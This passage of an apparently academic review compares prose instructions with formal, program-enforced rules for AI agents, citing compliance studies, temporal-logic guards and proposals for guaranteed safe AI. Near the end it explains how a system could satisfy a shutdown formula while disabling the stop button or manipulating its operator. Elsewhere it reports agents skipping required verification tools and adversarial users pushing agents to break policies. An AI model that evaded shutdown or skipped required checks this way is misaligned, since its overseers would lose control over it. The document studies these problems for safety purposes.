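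| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7 | 20.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

All four sentences translate to the same formula, changed(f) → marked(f) for every function f, which means that every function the agent changed must have the comment. Yet Sonnet 5 complied in 72% of sessions with one wording and 17% with another. This is the paraphrase problem again, in a recent commercial model and with a rule that is hard to misunderstand.

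The results give little support for writing prose that imitates logic. The conditional sentence, which is closest to the formula, did worse than the direct one with all three models for which wording made a significant difference. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that the agent overlooks the rule more easily because it has to judge whether the condition applies to its own action. They used only one sentence per style, so the particular words may matter more than the style.

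The researchers needed a program to score the sessions. They could have run the same program at the end of each session and sent the agent back to add any missing comments.

### More explicit procedures, one step at a time

Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, come close to separating the wording of a procedure from its enforcement. They used written procedures from 12 areas of business, such as classifying dangerous goods and checking new customers. An agent had to carry out each procedure by calling software tools and then give a decision.

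In one condition, the researchers rewrote the procedures in a stricter style of English, borrowed from internet standards, in which MUST marks a requirement and SHOULD marks a recommendation. In another, a server released the rewritten procedure one step at a time, and the model had to report on each step before it could see the next. The table shows the results for DeepSeek V3.2. A run counts as following the procedure if the model called at least half of the expected tools.

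| What the model receives | Correct | Correct and followed the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Original procedure | 60.8% | 60.6% |
| Original procedure and a list of tools | 61.5% | 61.2% |
| Rewritten procedure | 82.6% | 78.4% |
| Rewritten procedure, one step at a time | 78.0% | 77.8% |

The rewriting brought a gain of 22 points, but Schabert and Peters report that inserting the capitalized keywords alone made a negligible difference. The useful rewriting also stated which tool to use for each step, gave exact thresholds for decisions and covered unusual cases. The original had left out this information, which ordinary prose could also have conveyed.

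Releasing the steps one at a time made this model slightly less accurate, because it could no longer look ahead or correct the procedure along the way, but all four models followed the procedure more often. When the task was to check businesses that want to become customers, 31% to 49% of the models' correct answers had come from runs that used none of the required verification tools. With stepwise delivery, that share fell to between 0% and 8%. Across all areas, the share of runs that followed the procedure rose from 76–95% to 95–99%, depending on the model. But if a run must call every expected tool to count, two of the stronger models did worse with stepwise delivery, falling from 87% to 84% and from 89% to 83%.

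The weakest model, Ministral 3 8B, gained 6.5 points in correct answers that followed the procedure, while the stronger models lost a little raw accuracy. An external progress tracker seems to help most when the model can't track its progress on its own.

### Plans that a program carries out

Several systems go further and let a program decide which step comes next, as Sun and colleagues' interpreter did for their grid-world agent. The plans people write for these systems often mix formal and natural language. In *FlowAgent* (2025), a plan for booking a hospital appointment lists which tools must be used before others and describes the rest of the procedure in English and pseudo-code.

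*RunAgent* uses even less formal notation. Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues (2026), in *RunAgent*, let the author write each step in free English and reserve a few keywords. A hypothetical plan for arranging a meeting might look like this:

```
1. List the people who have to attend.
2. FORALL people on the list, find the hours when they are free.
3. Find the hours that everyone has in common.
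4. IF there are none, GOTO 6.
5. Propose the earliest of them and stop.
6. Explain that no time suits everyone.
```

The program detects the keywords and handles the jumps and repetitions, so the model can't stop after checking three of five people. Only the order of the steps has a fixed meaning. A language model still judges whether the condition after IF is true, so an author can write "IF the client sounds annoyed" without defining a proposition for it.

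With GPT-4o, now an old model, RunAgent solved 81.1% of a set of calendar problems. GPT-4o alone solved 58.3%, and only 46.9% with the same kind of plan in its prompt. So the plan helped only when a program carried it out. RunAgent could also write and run code, check each step against constraints and retry after errors. It still solved 75.4% without the constraint checks, but Srivastava and colleagues did not test the keywords on their own.

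In *COVENANT* (Wang, Zheng and Wei, 2026), a language model labels the parts of a workflow written in ordinary prose, and a compiler turns them into a graph of steps and decisions. A controller then leads the agent through the graph one node at a time. Across 25 combinations of agent software and model, the success rate on 120 tasks rose from 43.2% to 73.1%.

A smaller test of one of these combinations indicates where such gains come from. The agent alone succeeded on 40.0% of 85 tasks. Success was 42.4% when the system only hid tools whose prerequisites were missing, and 70.6% when the controller also chose the path. Checking and repairing each step raised it to 74.1%. The workflow's notation mattered much less than whether the agent or the controller chose the next step, although the variants came from two versions of the software.

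On airline tasks, the compiled workflow lowered success by four points. In one task, the prose told the agent to cancel "every" reservation that met certain conditions, but the graph had no explicit way to represent this repetition, and the agent often stopped after cancelling one.

A program can also replace the model. *Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes rules for auditing disputes about damaged parcels at a delivery company. The rules gave the right decision in 79.6% of 993 cases when written as a Python program, but in only 69.8% when given to Claude Opus 4.6 as a prompt, which is worse than approving every appeal (74.6%). However, people had spent 22 days improving the program, and Zha and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of this work from the effect of turning the rules into code. On another set of 139 cases, Opus with a minimal prompt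 did better than the program (82.7% against 74.1%).

### Authenticate before access

Sometimes a developer only needs to rule out certain actions rather than plan the agent's whole route. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues built a system for this called Agent-C, described in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), and tested it on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. The shop's policy requires the agent to confirm the customer's identity before doing anything else.

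A first attempt in temporal logic might be ¬details W authenticated, where "details" means that the agent looks up an order. W is the weak form of "until", which doesn't require the customer ever to authenticate. This formula is too permissive, because a customer who has logged in could then ask for anyone's order. The rule needs a separate condition for each order o:

¬details(o) W owner_confirmed(o)

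Here owner_confirmed(o) means that an earlier lookup succeeded and returned the user ID of the person who placed order o. Agent-C's own language expresses this with a "before" clause that compares the lookup's output with the shop's records. Suppose a customer named Sofia asks to return a camera.

| Proposed action | What the program finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Look up Sofia's order | no earlier lookup of a customer | blocked, and the model must propose something else |
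| Look up the customer by email | no rule against it | runs and returns Sofia's ID |
| Look up Sofia's order | the ID matches the order's owner | runs |
| Look up a stranger's order | the ID doesn't match | blocked |

With commercial models, Agent-C checks each complete tool call and asks the model for another if the call breaks a rule. The unrestricted agents had the same policy in their prompts as English text. For ordinary tasks, the table gives the percentage in which the agent complied with the policy and the percentage in which it both complied and finished the task. For adversarial tasks, in which a user tried to make the agent break a rule, the table gives the percentage in which the agent complied.

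| Model and setting | Complied | Complied and finished | Complied, adversarial user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0 → 100 | 76.5 → 80.5 | 23.5 → 100 |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9 → 100 | 71.0 → 73.6 | 70.6 → 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0 → 100 | 42.0 → 43.5 | 47.1 → 100 |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3 → 100 | 38.0 → 42.8 | 78.4 → 100 |

Across all tasks, compliance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Neither model had to understand the formulas, because the checking program read them and the model only had to respond when the program rejected a call.

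The perfect scores follow from the design, because the program blocks anything that breaks the formal rules. An agent that refused every request would also score 100%. The column for finished tasks is more informative. It shows that the rules did not make the agent less useful, although some of the gains are small enough to be due to chance.

A comparison on a smaller open model, Qwen3-32B, gives some idea of what the formal notation contributed. Without any guard, the model complied with the policy in 38% of the shop's ordinary tasks. With DynaGuard, a second language model that reads the policy in English and vetoes calls, it complied in 77%, but the share of tasks it finished while complying fell from 26% to 10%. With Agent-C, it complied in all of the tasks and finished 53%. Enforcement based on prose therefore prevented many violations too, but it also blocked much legitimate work.

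Complying with the formula also doesn't guarantee complying with the policy. The shop allows refunds only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card, but the formal clause that Kamath and colleagues print accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card". Unless the shop's software also checks the card, a refund to somebody else's gift card would count as compliant.

### Enforcement on newer models

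In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 translate whole manuals into LTL and constraints on the arguments of tool calls. They treat the remaining task as a game between the agent and its surroundings. A call is unsafe if it leads to a position from which the agent can no longer guarantee compliance. The system blocks such calls and suggests a call that would advance the task, because agents tend to repeat a blocked call if they are told only that it was blocked.

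Success here means that the agent completed a task correctly in all five attempts, which is a good measure of predictability. GPT-5.4 mini's success rate rose from 34% to 61% on airline tasks and from 21% to 40% on shop tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 55% to 64% on airline tasks and from 23% to 26% on shop tasks. These figures are far below Agent-C's 100%, partly because they require the agent to finish the task every time. The benchmark's own evaluator also judged the runs, so mistakes in translating the manual could lower the score. A language model also has to turn text such as "the distance is 700 km" into propositions, and it can make mistakes in doing so.

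Blocking tool calls that break a rule doesn't help every model. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) gave seven models procedures with up to 50 required tool calls. When a program blocked rule-breaking calls and issued a warning, compliance improved for five of the models, in one case from 0.60 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. Compliance fell slightly for the other two, which started with high scores. When the program ended the run after repeated violations, three of the seven did worse than in either other setting, probably because they had no chance to recover.

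The models mostly chose the right tools but used them in the wrong order. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the correct final answer 94% of the time but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall sequence. A test of final answers alone would have missed this problem. Temporal logic is designed to express requirements about order.

Elkoussy and Perez also used the formulas to train a small model, Qwen3-4B. The model still received its instructions in prose, but half of its reward came from complying with the formulas. The rest came from correct answers and similarity to a reference solution. On types of procedure absent from its training, its accuracy rose from 8% to 46% and its compliance from 0.63 to 0.80. Formal rules can thus provide an exact reward that is easy to compute, which language interfaces usually lack, without the user or the model reading the rules. But an expert has to write the rules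 for each real workplace, and Elkoussy and Perez did not study how mistakes in the rules would affect training.

### What clients ask for

Formulas work well for customer service rules about logins and refunds. Freelance work is a harder test of coverage, the share of tasks people want done that they can state through an interface and an agent can act on. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on real paid projects, using the client's brief and files. People judge whether the result is at least as good as a human professional's.

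The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. A little over a year later, Anthropic (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The instructions were in prose throughout, so all of this improvement came from the agents.

Some of the briefs have parts that a formula could express. One asks for a paper in the format of an engineering conference, and a program can check its margins, fonts and equation numbering. Another asks for a game in which falling objects merge when two of the same kind touch. That rule is easy to write as G(touch → X merged) for each kind of object. But the formula would also be true of a game that nobody enjoys, or one in which no two objects ever touch.

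A video advertisement for a tree-care company is even harder to specify with a formula. A formula can require the video to last 60 seconds and show the right telephone number. It can't require the video to make viewers want to call unless someone has built a detector for that, and a reliable detector would be more valuable than the advertisement itself. Nothing currently works as well as natural language for describing projects like this, but because their goals are vague, people have to judge the results.

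The index is weak evidence about predictability, because a client who hires an agent with a 41% success rate can't tell beforehand whether a given project will succeed. The projects also come from a market where clients had already managed to describe what they wanted in words, so the index includes only projects that can be described in prose.

### Goals that a computer can check completely

Mathematics is at the opposite end. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a person can write a theorem as a precise statement, and a small program checks whether a proposed proof proves it. The statement is a complete formal goal and needs no labelling function, because everything it mentions is defined in Lean.

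The agent that searches for the proof can then be erratic, because the checker can reject a thousand nonsensical attempts with almost no computation. Most tasks in the world are different, because an attempt has consequences before anyone can evaluate it. For example, a robot that breaks the vase it is delivering can't try again with the same vase.

The remaining danger is a statement that doesn't mean what its author intended. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, which has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Someone might write it in Lean like this:

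```
theorem fermat (a b c n : ℕ) (h : n > 2) :
    a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

This statement of Fermat's theorem omits the condition that a and b are positive. In Lean, ℕ includes zero, and 0³ + 1³ = 1³, so an agent asked to prove or refute the statement would quickly refute it. The checker would rightly accept the refutation, although Fermat's theorem is true. The opposite mistake is to include assumptions that contradict each other, which lets the agent prove anything.

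A person therefore still has to read the statement, but not the proof, which may be thousands of times longer. This is easier for mathematicians than for the users of a household robot, because mathematicians agree on what most of their terms mean. But much of what they ask for, such as "find a simpler proof" or "explain why this is true", is not a Lean statement, and a reader has to judge the result.

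### Norms for every task

Developers also use prose for instructions that a model should follow whatever it is doing. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of specification and enforcement, describes Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model on written principles, as the foundation of AI systems now in use. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models but had not yet used it in training. The draft puts human control above finishing a task, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026). It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

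The clause about shutdown looks like a good candidate for a formula:

G(stop_signal → X halted)

This formula requires the system to halt by the next step whenever someone sends the stop signal. But an "if … then" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so a system that disabled the button, or talked its operator out of pressing it, would satisfy the formula forever. A designer can prevent the first trick by adding G ¬button_disabled, but preventing the second requires a detector that distinguishes honest advice from manipulation. "Work around the rules" is harder still to formalize, because it depends on what each rule is for. A human reader of the prose sees immediately that these tricks break the code, and a language model probably does too.

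However, a model can understand a norm without following it. Claude Opus 5 complied with a single unambiguous instruction about code comments in at most 78% of sessions, a rate that would be too low for a rule about shutdown.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want much stronger assurance. Their proposal has three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a formal specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee may be a probability, such as

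Pr[τ ⊨ S] ≥ 1 − ε,

where S is the safety specification, τ is a course of events under the world model, and ε is the largest acceptable risk of a violation. Agent-C checks one action at a time against fixed rules about software. This proposal is meant to cover consequences too, including those in the physical world.

One objection concerns the world model. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs about physical events will at best describe rough approximations over short periods. A second objection concerns S itself. The obvious specification, "causes no harm", needs a predicate for harm, and people don't agree on one. A surgeon cuts a patient open, a newspaper ruins a corrupt politician, and a new product puts a competitor out of business. Anyone who writes a formula to classify all such cases has to take a position in moral and legal disputes,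 and the proof would then guarantee that the system conforms to that position. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* adds the practical objection that no current system can turn ambiguous requirements in ordinary language into correct and complete safety specifications for open-ended tasks.

Proponents answer that a specification can be useful without defining harm in general. It can rule out particular outcomes in a limited domain, use cautious definitions where a concept is unclear, and leave the rest to other safeguards. AI systems could help draft and criticise it, and people would make the final decision.

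This answer works well for some dangers and poorly for others, so its value depends largely on which dangers matter most. To guarantee that a machine never produces any of a hundred listed toxins, its designers need the list, a reliable chemical test and a model of the machine, but the guarantee would not cover a toxin missing from the list. To guarantee that an assistant never manipulates the person it is talking to, they would first need to define manipulation, and a cautious definition might rule out giving any advice.
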